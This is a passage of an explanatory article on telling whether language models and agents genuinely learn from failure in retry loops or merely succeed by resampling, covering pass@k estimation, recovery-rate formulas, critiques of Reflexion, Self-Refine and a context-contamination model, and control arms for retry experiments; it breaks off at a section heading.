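# Telling adaptation after failure from independent resampling in language model retries

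## What a successful second attempt can mean

Developers often run large language models in loops that check the result and try again when it is wrong. A coding assistant may rewrite a function after it fails a test, and a software agent, meaning a model that can run commands and edit files over many steps, may abandon one line of work and start over. Many second attempts succeed. The model may have learned from its failure, as a programmer does from an error message, but because it picks its words partly at random, it can also fail a task and then pass it by chance.

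If the model learned nothing from the failure, recording it, explaining it and feeding it back wastes money and can make the next attempt less likely to work.

### Why the same prompt can fail and then pass

At each step a language model computes a score for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. That token joins the text, and the model computes new scores from the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the draw spreads over the candidates. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

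p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the model samples the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5, and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, its probability approaches 100%, a limit called greedy decoding.

Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, a small early difference can grow into a different solution. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect in software agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran each agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues with automated tests, and found that runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. One agent, built on the open model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks in an average single attempt. Averaged over tasks, the chance that at least one of five attempts would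 succeed was 52.9%, and the chance that all five would was 15.5%. Five attempts at a task therefore had a 37.4% chance of producing a mixture of passes and failures, although no attempt had access to any other. Someone who saw a failure and then a pass on one of those tasks could easily have mistaken it for learning.

Setting the temperature to zero often fails to remove the randomness. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. A busy server changes that order when it processes requests in larger or smaller groups. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports a test by the company Thinking Machines in which 1,000 identical requests to one large model produced 80 different outputs, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one agent's success rate ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over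 ten runs at temperature zero.

The opposite can happen on a small local machine. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran code models on a single consumer graphics card and found that greedy retries returned the same program byte for byte, so a second draw could not help until the temperature was raised. Some providers no longer let users choose the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. Because the temperature setting alone does not reveal how often a fresh draw succeeds, an experimenter has to measure that rate under the same settings as the retry under study.

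### The retry loop, step by step

Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list. In one attempt, meaning one complete try from prompt to final answer, the model writes `sorted(nums)[-2]`. A test calls the function on the list [5, 5, 3]. The function returns 5 instead of 3, so the verdict, which is only whether the attempt passed or failed, is "fail". The test may also supply feedback, meaning any information about the failed attempt beyond the verdict, which here would be the failing input, the expected value and the returned value.

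The loop then prompts the model again. It can resend the original prompt unchanged, which makes the second attempt a plain retry. Generating attempts this way, without passing information from one attempt to another, is independent resampling. Or the loop can add something about the failure, such as a notice, the failed program, the feedback or a written lesson, which makes the next attempt an informed retry. Suppose the model now writes `sorted(set(nums))[-2]`, which discards duplicates first. The test passes and the loop stops. If the test had failed, the loop would have continued until an attempt passed or it reached its attempt limit.

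The new program may remove duplicates because the feedback exposed one. But the word "distinct" was already in the prompt, so the model might also have written the correct version without feedback. If it does so in four out of ten fresh attempts, a plain retry would have fixed the problem 40% of the time. A single success can't show which of the two happened. Telling them apart requires comparing the recovery rate, the share of failed first attempts whose next attempt passes, between informed and plain retries over many failures.

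### What can turn a failure into a success

Another draw is the simplest cause, and every retry benefits from it unless decoding is fully deterministic.

Telling a model only that it failed may also help. A model that reads "your previous attempt was wrong" might check its work more carefully or drop the most obvious reading of the question. Researchers can measure this effect with a notice-only control, a retry in which the model is told only that its last attempt failed.

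A failure also rules out one answer. For someone guessing among four options, learning that one is wrong raises the chance of success from 25% to 33%, and on a yes-or-no question it reveals the answer. This is a limited use of the failure, because it requires no understanding of why the answer was wrong. Ruling out one program helps very little, because countless wrong programs remain.

A second attempt can also succeed because of the content of the feedback, which is what most people mean when they say that a model learns from its mistakes. In the example, the failing list points to duplicates as the problem. An experimenter can test whether such content matters by replacing the feedback with placebo feedback, which is text of the same form and length without the task-relevant content.

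Finally, informed retries tend to use more tokens. A model that writes a diagnosis before it writes code does more computation on the problem, which might help regardless of the diagnosis's content. In Verma's experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used 345,000 output tokens over the whole benchmark when its retries included a written diagnosis, compared with 63,000 for plain retries.

### Three possible results

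An informed retry may behave like a fresh draw, in which case the text about the failure doesn't change the probability of any possible next answer. It may instead depend on the failure and do worse than a fresh draw, for instance because of anchoring, where showing a failed attempt in the prompt makes the model more likely to produce a near-copy of it. Or it may depend on the failure and do better. Only this last case can count as adaptation, which means that informed retries succeed more often than plain retries on the same failures because of what the failures revealed.

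Retries with and without feedback can succeed equally often even when the failure influences the retries with feedback. Suppose plain retries recover 40 of 100 failed attempts. On half of the attempts, feedback exposes the bug and raises the recovery rate to 60%, while on the other half the model copies its old mistake and the rate drops to 20%. The retries with feedback also recover 40 (30 plus 10), although the failure influenced every one of them. Verma found something close to this in a model with 7 billion parameters. After up to eight retries, it had solved 82.0% of the tasks by plain resampling and 81.0% when it saw its failed program and the test output, a statistical tie. But the retries did depend on the failed program, since across the three model sizes 33–68% of retries made after seeing it were nearly identical to it, against 2–14% of plain retries.

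A higher success rate does not prove adaptation either. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had a model write programs for a simulated robot arm and collected 252 failures. After each failure, the model received short instructions from a fixed table that matched them to the type of failure, such as an instruction to grasp the object before lifting it. These retries recovered 85.3% of the failures within five tries, compared with 68.3% for plain retries. But in a control where the model received instructions written for a different type of failure on the same task, retries recovered 86.1%. The confidence intervals allow for a difference of several points either way, but the most likely explanation is that the instructions were good general advice about the task, regardless of what had gone wrong. On another task, which required gripping a nut by its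 rim, the table's instructions were to grip objects at the centre, and retries with them recovered 82.5% of failures, compared with 97.5% for plain retries.

### Which baseline fits which loop

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about whether feedback helps. In Verma's tests, the model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of its tasks in one attempt and 68.8% when it could retry with feedback, an apparent gain of 12.2 points. With the same number of retries without feedback, it solved 74.9%. A single attempt is therefore the wrong baseline for a loop that gets several, and the right one depends on what information the loop has about its own results.

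Some retry loops use an accurate check to decide when to stop, such as running a program on the same tests that determine its score. Such a loop succeeds if any of its attempts succeeds, so the matching baseline is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task passes, averaged over tasks. A loop that allows up to five attempts in total should be compared with pass@5.

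Other loops rely on a checker that makes mistakes, such as tests that the model wrote itself or a second model that grades the output. Pass@k would be too demanding a baseline for these loops, since it counts a success whenever any attempt is correct, even if nobody could have identified the correct one. The fair comparison is best-of-n with the same checker, which draws n independent attempts and keeps the one that the checker rates highest. If the informed loop still does better, a good checker cannot explain the difference, because both methods used the same one.

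A loop may also have no verdict from a checker, as when a model rereads its answer to a maths question and decides for itself whether to change it. The natural baseline is then a majority vote over independent samples, which needs no checker either. In their survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues name all three kinds of baseline and criticise many studies of self-correction for using none of them. They also distinguish the claim that a corrected answer beats the model's first answer from the claim that it beats what other methods would have produced, which papers often conflate. Whichever baseline applies, it should have the same budget as the loop, measured in attempts or, better, in tokens.

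### Reflexion and Self-Refine

Two papers from March 2023 popularized the idea that language models can improve by reflecting on their failures. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a short note on what went wrong after a failed trial and reads its recent notes before the next one. People often cite the paper as an example of a missing baseline, which is only partly fair because its baselines vary by experiment.

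On ALFWorld, a set of 134 household tasks played out in text, the baseline agent also got repeated trials. When a run looked stuck, the software reset the environment and started again without a note, which amounts to a plain retry. The baseline stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials, while the agent with notes went on to complete 130 tasks. The paper reports an advantage of 22 percentage points after 12 trials. This is evidence that the notes helped, although no arm received notes from a different task or a bare notice of failure.

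On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the baselines could also retry the questions they had failed, at a temperature of 0.7, but they recovered none of them. Reflexion raised accuracy by 14 points in the version where the model already had the relevant text. Shinn and colleagues also tried showing the model its last attempt without a written reflection, and adding the reflection raised accuracy by another 8 points. However, each attempt was checked against the answer key before the next one, which Kamoi and colleagues call unrealistic because no such key exists in real use. The check also required an exact match, so some of the recovered questions may have needed only a different wording, which the model could have tried simply because it was told that its answer was wrong.

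The best-known result rests on the weakest comparison. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, Reflexion with GPT-4 scored 91.0%, against 80.1% for GPT-4 alone with one sample per problem. Reflexion could make several attempts and check them against tests it had written itself, so the fair comparison was best-of-n sampling with those tests. The results table includes CodeT, a method that scores sampled programs with self-written tests, but only with the weaker GPT-3.5. Results on MBPP, a similar benchmark, show how much the quality of the tests mattered. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed the self-written tests were wrong, against 1.4% on HumanEval, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% that GPT-4 scored with a single sample.

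An ablation on 50 hard Rust problems tested the loop with parts removed. A single sample solved 60% of the problems, as did repeated attempts with self-written tests but no reflection. Reflection without tests solved 52%, and the full loop, with both, solved 68%. The gap between 60% and 68% is four problems, and none of the conditions drew independent samples and filtered them through the tests.

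In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, for up to four rounds. Nothing outside the model checks the answers, and the loop revises good ones along with bad ones. Across seven tasks, scores rose by an average of about 20 percentage points over the same model's first output. Maths was the exception, with GPT-3.5 staying at 64.1% and rising to 68.9% only when an outside source identified which answers were wrong. Plain retries on those wrong answers would also have raised the score, but the paper does not measure by how much.

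Madaan and colleagues tested whether extra samples could explain their results by comparing one refined output with four independent samples from ChatGPT. Human judges still preferred the refined output. This is a serious control for tasks judged by preference, but it does not extend to tasks with a right answer. They also varied the criticism on a task that asked for faster code. ChatGPT improved 23.9% of programs in one step, 24.8% when it revised without criticism, 26.0% with generic criticism and 27.5% with specific criticism. Making the criticism specific therefore accounted for less than half of the 3.6-point gain.

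Kamoi and colleagues also object that on some tasks the prompt for the first answer contained instructions or examples that did not fit the task, including wrong target labels, while the prompts for the later rounds were sound. On those tasks, part of the improvement may have come from the better prompts.

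## What independent resampling predicts for the second attempt

To judge whether an informed retry made use of a failure, an experimenter needs to know how often a plain retry would have succeeded. A plain retry runs the same model on the same prompt, with no information about the failure. Even so, the success rate of first attempts is far too high an estimate on most benchmarks. Only failed tasks get a second attempt, and hard tasks fail more often than easy ones, so second attempts face a harder mix of tasks than first attempts did.

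Two assumptions are enough to calculate the size of this effect. First, each task has a fixed success rate p, the probability that one fresh attempt passes under the experiment's settings. Second, attempts at the same task are independent, like repeated tosses of one biased coin. Success rates can differ between tasks, with mean μ, which equals pass@1, and variance σ².

### Estimating pass@k

An experimenter cannot observe p directly, only that the model passed a task c times in n attempts. The standard estimator of pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's early code model Codex. For each task it is

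1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and pass@k for the benchmark is the average over tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of possible groups of k attempts without a single pass. If fewer than k attempts failed, every group contains a pass and the estimate for the task is 1. Chen and colleagues drew 200 attempts per problem and estimated pass@k for k up to 100.

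Suppose a model attempts three tasks five times each and passes 4, 2 and 0 times.

| Task | Passes in 5 attempts | pass@1 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.80 | 1 − 0/10 = 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 0.40 | 1 − 3/10 = 0.70 |
| C | 0 | 0.00 | 1 − 10/10 = 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.567 |

Inserting each task's observed pass rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, instead of doing the combinatorial calculation, gives an average that is too low. For k = 2, the task values are 0.96, 0.64 and 0, which average 0.533. Chen and colleagues warn against this shortcut because it is biased. It amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so the same failed attempt can count twice.

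A worse mistake is to apply the formula to the benchmark's average pass rate. This treats all three tasks as equally hard and gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, which is too high. The error grows with k. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9% for the DeepSWE-preview agent, but applying the formula to the average pass@1 predicts a pass@5 of 88%.

### The recovery rate after one failure

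A task with success rate p fails on the first attempt and passes on the second with probability (1 − p)p. Averaging over tasks gives the share of tasks that fail and then pass. Dividing by the share that fail at first gives the recovery rate r of a plain retry:

r = E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

Here E stands for the average over tasks. The numerator equals E[p] − E[p²]. Since the variance σ² is E[p²] − μ², the numerator is μ − μ² − σ², or μ(1 − μ) − σ². Dividing by 1 − μ leaves

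r = μ − σ² / (1 − μ)

The subtracted term is zero only if every task has the same success rate. If the rates differ, plain retries succeed less often than first attempts, and the gap grows with the variance of the rates.

*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026), a study of what retries cost, derives the same relation and illustrates it with a benchmark in which half the tasks have a success rate of 0.9 and half have a success rate of 0.1. First attempts succeed half the time. But only 10% of the failures come from the easy tasks, so a plain retry after a failure succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The variance of the success rates is 0.16, so the formula gives the same result, 0.5 − 0.16/0.5 = 0.18. If every task had a success rate of 0.5, first attempts would still succeed half the time, but plain retries would recover 50% of the failures instead of 18%.

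The relation has another form that makes benchmarks easier to compare. For a given mean, the largest possible variance is μ(1 − μ), which occurs when every task either always passes or always fails. Let ρ be the actual variance as a fraction of this maximum, a quantity that statisticians call the intraclass correlation. Then

r = μ(1 − ρ)

A plain retry after a failure succeeds 1 − ρ times as often as a first attempt. If ρ is 0.5, it succeeds half as often.

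The recovery rate also connects pass@1 to pass@2. A task is solved within two attempts if the first succeeds, or if the first fails and the second succeeds, so pass@2 = μ + (1 − μ)r. Anyone with both figures for independent attempts can solve for r without the individual runs.

### Calculating the prediction from repeated attempts

With several independent attempts per task, an experimenter can estimate the plain-retry rate without running a single retry. Any failed attempt can play the part of the first attempt, and any other attempt at the same task can play the part of the retry. Among the n(n − 1) ordered pairs for a task, c(n − c) have a failure followed by a pass. If every task has the same number of attempts, the estimate is

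r̂ = Σ [c(n − c) / (n − 1)] / Σ (n − c)

where both sums run over tasks. In the example, task A contributes 4 × 1/4 = 1 to the numerator, task B contributes 2 × 3/4 = 1.5, and task C contributes nothing. There are 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 failures, so the estimate is 2.5/9 = 0.278.

The other four attempts at task A all passed, so a retry would have recovered its single failure. For each of the three failures on task B, two of the other four attempts passed, so the expected recovery is one half. All five attempts at task C failed, so the expected recovery there is zero. The recovery rate falls from 0.40 to 0.278 because more than half of the failures came from task C, which the model never solved. The result agrees with the pass@k estimator, since 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.278 = 0.567.

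*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) uses this kind of calculation as a control. It examines a strategy in which a software agent tries a task at low reasoning effort and, if it fails, retries at high effort. To check that the gain does not come just from having a second attempt, the paper estimates how often a low-effort retry would succeed by averaging over all ordered pairs of recorded low-effort runs on each task. For all five models, switching to high effort succeeded more often than a second low-effort attempt would have. The same pairs could serve as the baseline for a retry with feedback.

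Huang notes that recorded attempts predict fresh retries only if both come from the same distribution. The recorded attempts must therefore come from the same model and settings as the retries.

### How widely success rates spread

The correction matters because, in practice, success rates spread over most of the range from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues display three HumanEval problems, chosen as examples of varied difficulty, that one version of Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On the three together, a first attempt succeeds 36% of the time, and a plain retry after a failure succeeds 12% of the time.

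Current models show the same pattern on harder tasks. *CWE-bench* (2026) gives each agent four attempts at each of 250 security repair tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks, none on 68, and some on 44. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four on 132 tasks, none on 52, and some on 66. Their pass@1 scores are within three points of each other, but the counts imply that independent retries would recover 11% to 16% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 16% to 26% of Claude Opus 5.5's, depending on how many attempts passed on the mixed tasks.

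Fewer of Claude Opus 5.5's failures fall on tasks that it never solves, so in a retry loop with feedback it could recover more often than the other model even if the feedback helped it no more. Comparing the two models therefore requires a separate resampling baseline for each.

Pass@1 cannot provide that baseline either. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports arithmetic tests in 320 combinations of model, number base, operation and digit count, with 32 attempts per problem. In 235 of these combinations, every problem was answered correctly at least once. Retrying helped most where pass@1 was between about 0.05 and 0.35, but a low pass@1 was sometimes accompanied by no success in 32 attempts. Two sets of problems with the same low first-attempt accuracy can therefore have very different recovery rates.

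### After several failures

Each round removes more of the easy tasks, so the success rate of plain retries keeps falling. Huang shows that the formula for r applies at every round, with μ and σ² computed over the tasks still unsolved.

A simple model of the spread gives the whole sequence. Suppose the success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. It has two positive parameters, a and b, its mean is a/(a + b), and its density is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1). A task with success rate p fails m times in a row with probability (1 − p)^m. Among tasks that have failed m times, the density is therefore proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b+m−1), which is again a Beta distribution, with b + m in place of b. Its mean is the predicted success rate of the next attempt:

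a / (a + b + m)

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then a = b = 1, and successive attempts succeed with probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. If most tasks almost always pass or almost always fail, a and b are small and the first drop is steep. With a = b = 0.1, the first three probabilities are 50%, 8.3% and 4.5%.

Huang's data show such a sequence in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. He used four recorded runs of the agent with GPT-5 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. He arranged the runs in every order, stopped each sequence at the first success, and averaged the results. The runs were separate, so no attempt had access to an earlier failure. The third column below is calculated from his completion figures, and the fourth from a Beta distribution fitted to the first two attempts.

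| Attempt | Solved so far | Success rate on tasks still unsolved | Beta prediction | Cost per added success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | 59.7% | fitted | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | 15.9% | fitted | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | 7.1% | 9.2% | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | 4.8% | 6.4% | $10.14 |

The success rate of an unchanged agent falls from 60% to 5% over four attempts. The Beta curve only approximates this decline, which is somewhat steeper than predicted, so an experimenter with enough repeated attempts should calculate the rates directly. Each added success takes more compute than the last, mainly because more of the attempts fail. Because an unchanged agent can produce this decline, the same numbers from a retry loop with feedback would not by themselves show that the feedback had stopped working after the second attempt or that the agent had become stuck on its own mistakes.

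Late successes can mislead in the other direction. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes tests of small coding agents in which the baseline agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two modified agents later solved seven of those tasks, in 10 out of 664 runs. The paper treats these ten successes as no more than the unmodified agent might have achieved with further runs. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row (0.9^8). Likewise, a model that solves a task after many failures and a reflection step might have solved it without the reflection.

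### Two readings of a recovery rate

In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured first attempts and plain retries on 75 bugs selected from BugsInPy, a database of bugs in open-source Python projects. They ran a repair agent six times on each bug. With the model gpt-5.4-mini, 268 of 449 scored attempts (59.7%) passed. For each of the 181 failures, they reset the workspace and ran the agent again with the original prompt, and 29.8% of these plain retries passed. With the larger gpt-5.4, 365 of 450 first attempts (81.1%) passed, as did 43.5% of the plain retries on the 85 failures.

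In both cases the success rate fell by about half, although the retry prompt contained no information about the failure. The formula gives a ρ of about 0.50 for the smaller model and 0.46 for the larger one. All 181 of the smaller model's failures occurred on only 52 of the 75 tasks.

A recovery rate below pass@1 is therefore not evidence that the failure harmed the next attempt. Ye and colleagues also ran informed retries, and those that included the transcript of the failed attempt recovered 39.2% of the smaller model's failures. That rate was 9.4 points higher than the rate for plain retries, although the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing it with the first-attempt rate of 59.7% instead would make showing the transcript look harmful.

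A recovery rate above the prediction for plain retries is only a first sign of adaptation, because a bare notice of failure or a larger token budget could also raise the rate. Without repeated samples, the recovery rate can be compared with pass@1 instead. Independent retries can never succeed more often on average than first attempts, however difficulty is distributed across tasks, so if informed retries beat pass@1 by more than sampling error, something other than a fresh draw must have helped. This test is so demanding that in the BugsInPy study, the smaller model's informed retries could have succeeded twice as often as its plain retries and still failed it.

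Sampling error also affects the baseline. When Ye and colleagues later ran new plain retries, the recovery rates were 28% on 156 of the smaller model's failures and 48% on the larger model's 85 failures. For the larger model, the change from 43.5% to 48% is four more successes. If an informed retry beat a single round of plain retries by four or five points on so few failures, the baseline might have come out low by chance.

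The larger model's higher recovery rate does not show that it learns better from its mistakes, because neither model was given its failed first attempt when it retried.

### Repeated failures in image editing

*RetryRoute* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of measurements of this effect among the studies discussed here, all from image-editing models. It studied services that ask a model to edit a picture, have a judge model check the result, and try again if the judge rejects it. The tests covered open editing models on several benchmarks with two judges. In all 50 combinations of model, benchmark and judge, a retry after a failure succeeded 17–53% as often as a first try, which puts ρ in the formula between 0.47 and 0.83. The two BugsInPy ratios, 50% and 54%, are near the upper end of this range, and the OpenHands ratio, 27%, is well inside it.

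Cui and colleagues call these "sticky failures", but a failed edit could not affect the next one. Each retry used the original image and instruction with a new random seed, and the editing model had no access to the rejected picture. One model, FLUX.2 [klein], passed 67% of edits on the first try and 15% when retrying edits it had just failed. Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in difficulty between requests, and prove the same variance relation as Huang.

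They also extend it to pairs of models. If model A fails a task, the chance that model B solves it falls from its average by

Cov(p_A, p_B) / (1 − μ_A)

where p_A and p_B are the two models' success rates on a task, Cov is their covariance, and μ_A is the mean success rate of model A. The covariance is positive when tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. On one benchmark, a version of Qwen-Image-Edit passed 73.3% of all edits but only 43.6% of those that FLUX.2 [klein] had failed once. A failure by one model cannot impair a separate model that never sees it, so the whole drop of nearly 30 points must come from the selection of harder requests.

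This result suggests testing a second language model on the tasks that the first model failed. If the second model's success rate also drops sharply on those tasks, a drop in the first model's own retries is unsurprising. The check has limits because each model also has its own weaknesses. FLUX.2 [klein] did much worse than Qwen-Image-Edit on the requests that FLUX.2 [klein] had failed, which is consistent with those requests being particularly hard for FLUX.2 [klein].

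The image-editing data also show a problem with imperfect verdicts. In their main experiments, Cui and colleagues judged edits with a combination of two scoring models. One of these models, used alone with its own pass mark, confirmed 84–93% of first-try passes but only 51–75% of passes that came after a failure. This is probably because hard requests produce fewer good edits while the judge keeps accepting some bad ones, so false passes make up a larger share of later passes. A retry loop with an unreliable checker can therefore report false recoveries, whether or not the retries contain feedback.

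### The Context-Contaminated Restart Model

A theory of retries can go wrong by leaving out differences in difficulty. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes that failed attempts left in an agent's context contaminate the attempts that follow. In his Context-Contaminated Restart Model, an attempt consists of T steps, all of which must succeed. On the first attempt each step fails with probability ε₀. After any failed attempt the probability rises to ε₁ and stays there. The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T, and every later one with the lower probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T. The chance of success within K attempts is

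p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

The first term is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. The second is the chance that it fails and at least one of the K − 1 contaminated attempts succeeds.

Yang tested the model on results that Verdent, which sells a coding agent, published for SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 76.1% of the issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If all issues were equally hard and the attempts independent, it should have solved 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6%, within three. Yang attributes the shortfall of 17.4 points to contamination. By his formula, the success rate after a failure, p₁, would have fallen from 76.1% to 11.3%. With an assumed eight steps per attempt, the error rate per step would have risen sevenfold, from 3.4% to 23.9%.

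Yang chose two success probabilities to match two numbers, so the fit was almost certain to reproduce the data as closely as it does. The comparison with 98.6% also mistakenly applies the pass@k shortcut to a benchmark average, which assumes that every issue had the same 76.1% chance of being solved.

A mixture of easy and impossible tasks matches the data equally well without any contamination. Suppose the agent solves 81.2% of the issues with probability 0.937 on every attempt, and never solves the rest. Then pass@1 is 0.812 × 0.937 = 0.761 and pass@3 is 0.812 × (1 − 0.063³) = 0.812, which are Verdent's two numbers. On every issue, a retry is then as likely to succeed as the first attempt, so clearing the context would not help.

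More data of the same kind would not settle the matter, because another mixture reproduces Yang's formula for every K. Let a share w = (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁) of the tasks have the constant success rate p₁, and let all the others pass every time. After K independent attempts, the share of tasks still unsolved is

w(1 − p₁)^K = (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

which is exactly the probability of failure in Yang's model. For Verdent's figures, 27% of the issues would have a success rate of 11.3% and the other 73% would always pass. Since p₁ is below p₀, such a mixture always exists. A curve of success against the number of attempts can therefore never distinguish this form of contamination from a spread of difficulty, however many attempts it covers.

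It is also unclear whether the attempts shared a context. In its *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, Verdent defined pass@3 as success within "up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue", and justified the metric by pointing to how developers work through trials and rollbacks. Verdent did not specify whether later attempts had access to earlier ones, but Yang interprets the report as meaning that they did.

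Yang's own comparison data point towards task difficulty as the cause of Verdent's 17-point gap. He notes that two other agents, USEagent and OpenHands, made fresh, independent retries. USEagent solved 33.2% of tasks in one attempt and 49.5% in five, against the 86.7% expected if all tasks were equally hard. OpenHands solved 26.8% and 44.1%, against an expected 79.0%. These gaps of 37 and 35 points are about twice as large as Verdent's, and Yang attributes them to correlated task difficulty, which his model leaves out. If difficulty can produce gaps this large without contamination, it can also produce Verdent's.

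The contamination formula gives a "contaminated" success rate even for runs that could not have contaminated each other. The rate is just under 7% for USEagent and OpenHands. For Huang's separate OpenHands runs, which solved 59.7% of tasks after one attempt and 68.5% after three, it is 11.6%, close to Yang's 11.3% for Verdent. Yang's model also assumes a constant success rate from the second attempt onwards, but in Huang's runs the rate kept falling, from 16% to 7% to 5%, as expected if tasks vary in difficulty.

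Yang uses the model to give practical advice, including that clearing the context before a retry always helps and would have let Verdent's agent solve 21% more tasks. The first claim follows directly from his assumption that a contaminated attempt is worse than a clean one. The second depends on clean retries reaching a 98.6% success rate, which would require the agent to have a 76.1% chance of solving every issue on each attempt, including issues it had already failed three times.

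None of this shows that contamination is rare. Verma could detect anchoring because he ran retries both with and without the failed program in the prompt. The equivalent test for Verdent's agent would be to run fresh attempts on the issues it first failed. If these also succeeded about 11% of the time, the difficulty of the issues would be enough to explain the low success rate of its retries. If they succeeded much more often, and the original retries shared a context, contamination would become a serious possible explanation.

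## Controls that isolate what the failure contributes

If informed retries succeed more often than plain ones, something in their longer prompts helped. But those prompts usually add several things at once, such as a notice of failure, the failed attempt and an error message. One addition may help while another harms, and a comparison with plain retries measures only their combined effect. An experimenter can separate the effects by adding one item at a time and running a retry at each stage.

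### The ladder of control arms

The table lists five arms in the order they add ingredients. Each arm retries all 100 failed first attempts once, and the results are invented.

| Arm | Retry prompt | Recoveries | Change | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | Original prompt | 30 | | |
| Notice only | Adds a statement that the last attempt failed | 31 | +1 | Being told of the failure |
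| Failed attempt | Adds the attempt itself | 24 | −7 | Exposure to the attempt |
| Placebo feedback | Adds text that only looks like feedback | 25 | +1 | The form of feedback |
| True feedback | Replaces the placebo with real feedback | 34 | +9 | The content of feedback |

The content of the feedback adds 9 recoveries, but showing the model its failed program loses 7. Recoveries rise by 4 between the first arm and the last, so a developer who ran only those two arms might conclude that the feedback hardly matters. An obvious next step is to keep the feedback and drop the program.

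That would not necessarily raise the count from 34 to 41. Each step on the ladder measures what an ingredient adds to those already in the prompt, so the result can depend on the order in which they are added. An error message about line 12 is of little use if the prompt doesn't include line 12. Testing this requires a separate arm with feedback but no program.

Chance affects every step as well. Because all arms retry the same failures, the experimenter can compare them case by case. Cases that both arms recover, or that neither does, carry no information about which arm is better. The informative ones are the discordant pairs, where exactly one of the two arms succeeds. If the arms were equally good, each discordant pair would favour either arm with probability one half. Suppose true feedback alone recovers b cases and the placebo alone recovers c. The probability of a split at least this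 favourable to true feedback is then

p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b+c), summed over k from b to b + c

This is the exact one-sided McNemar test. In the example, the content effect of +9 could come from a split of 12 to 3, which gives p = 0.018, or 27 to 18, which gives p = 0.12. Both splits produce the same totals, so totals alone don't show how strong the evidence is. The two steps of +1 would be indistinguishable from zero under almost any split.

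### Neutral and mismatched placebos

An experimenter can build placebo feedback in two ways. A neutral placebo consists of generic advice, such as a reminder to handle edge cases. It doesn't mislead the model, but it lacks the concrete values and function names of real feedback, so part of the measured content effect could come from the presence of such details. Mismatched feedback is real feedback on some other failure. It looks like feedback on the current failure, but it can lead the model to try to fix a bug that its program does not have. If the model does better with true feedback than with mismatched feedback, the reason may be that the mismatched feedback did harm. Running both kinds shows how much the result depends on the choice of placebo.

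The source of mismatched feedback matters too. The mismatched robot instructions in Aphale and Singh's experiment came from the same task, so they could still contain useful advice. Instructions from a different task would have removed that advice.

### Written lessons and unrelated attempts

Some loops, such as Reflexion, replace the record of the failure with a written lesson. Compared with the true-feedback arm, this removes the failed attempt, turns the feedback into advice, and uses extra tokens to write the lesson. Suppose that a lesson arm in the example recovered 38 of the 100 failures. The 4 additional recoveries might come from good advice, or from removing the failed program, which had reduced recoveries by 7. To help separate these explanations, one further arm could show the raw feedback without the program, and another could show a lesson the model wrote about a different failure.

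A control outside the ladder tests the effect of prompt length, because a failed program adds a long block of code that might distract the model whatever it contains. The experimenter can replace the failed program with an attempt of similar length at an unrelated task. If these retries recover 31 of the 100 failures, as many as with the notice alone, the loss of 7 comes from seeing the model's own failed attempt. If they recover only 24, unrelated code of that length causes the same loss.

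*Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat failed calls to software tools, uses a similar control. The prompt shows a different wrong call failing with a genuine error message, and the call under study never appears. The substitute is still a plausible call for the same situation. According to the paper, the obvious refinement is to use a wholly unrelated call instead.

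### The ladder on 290 hard cases

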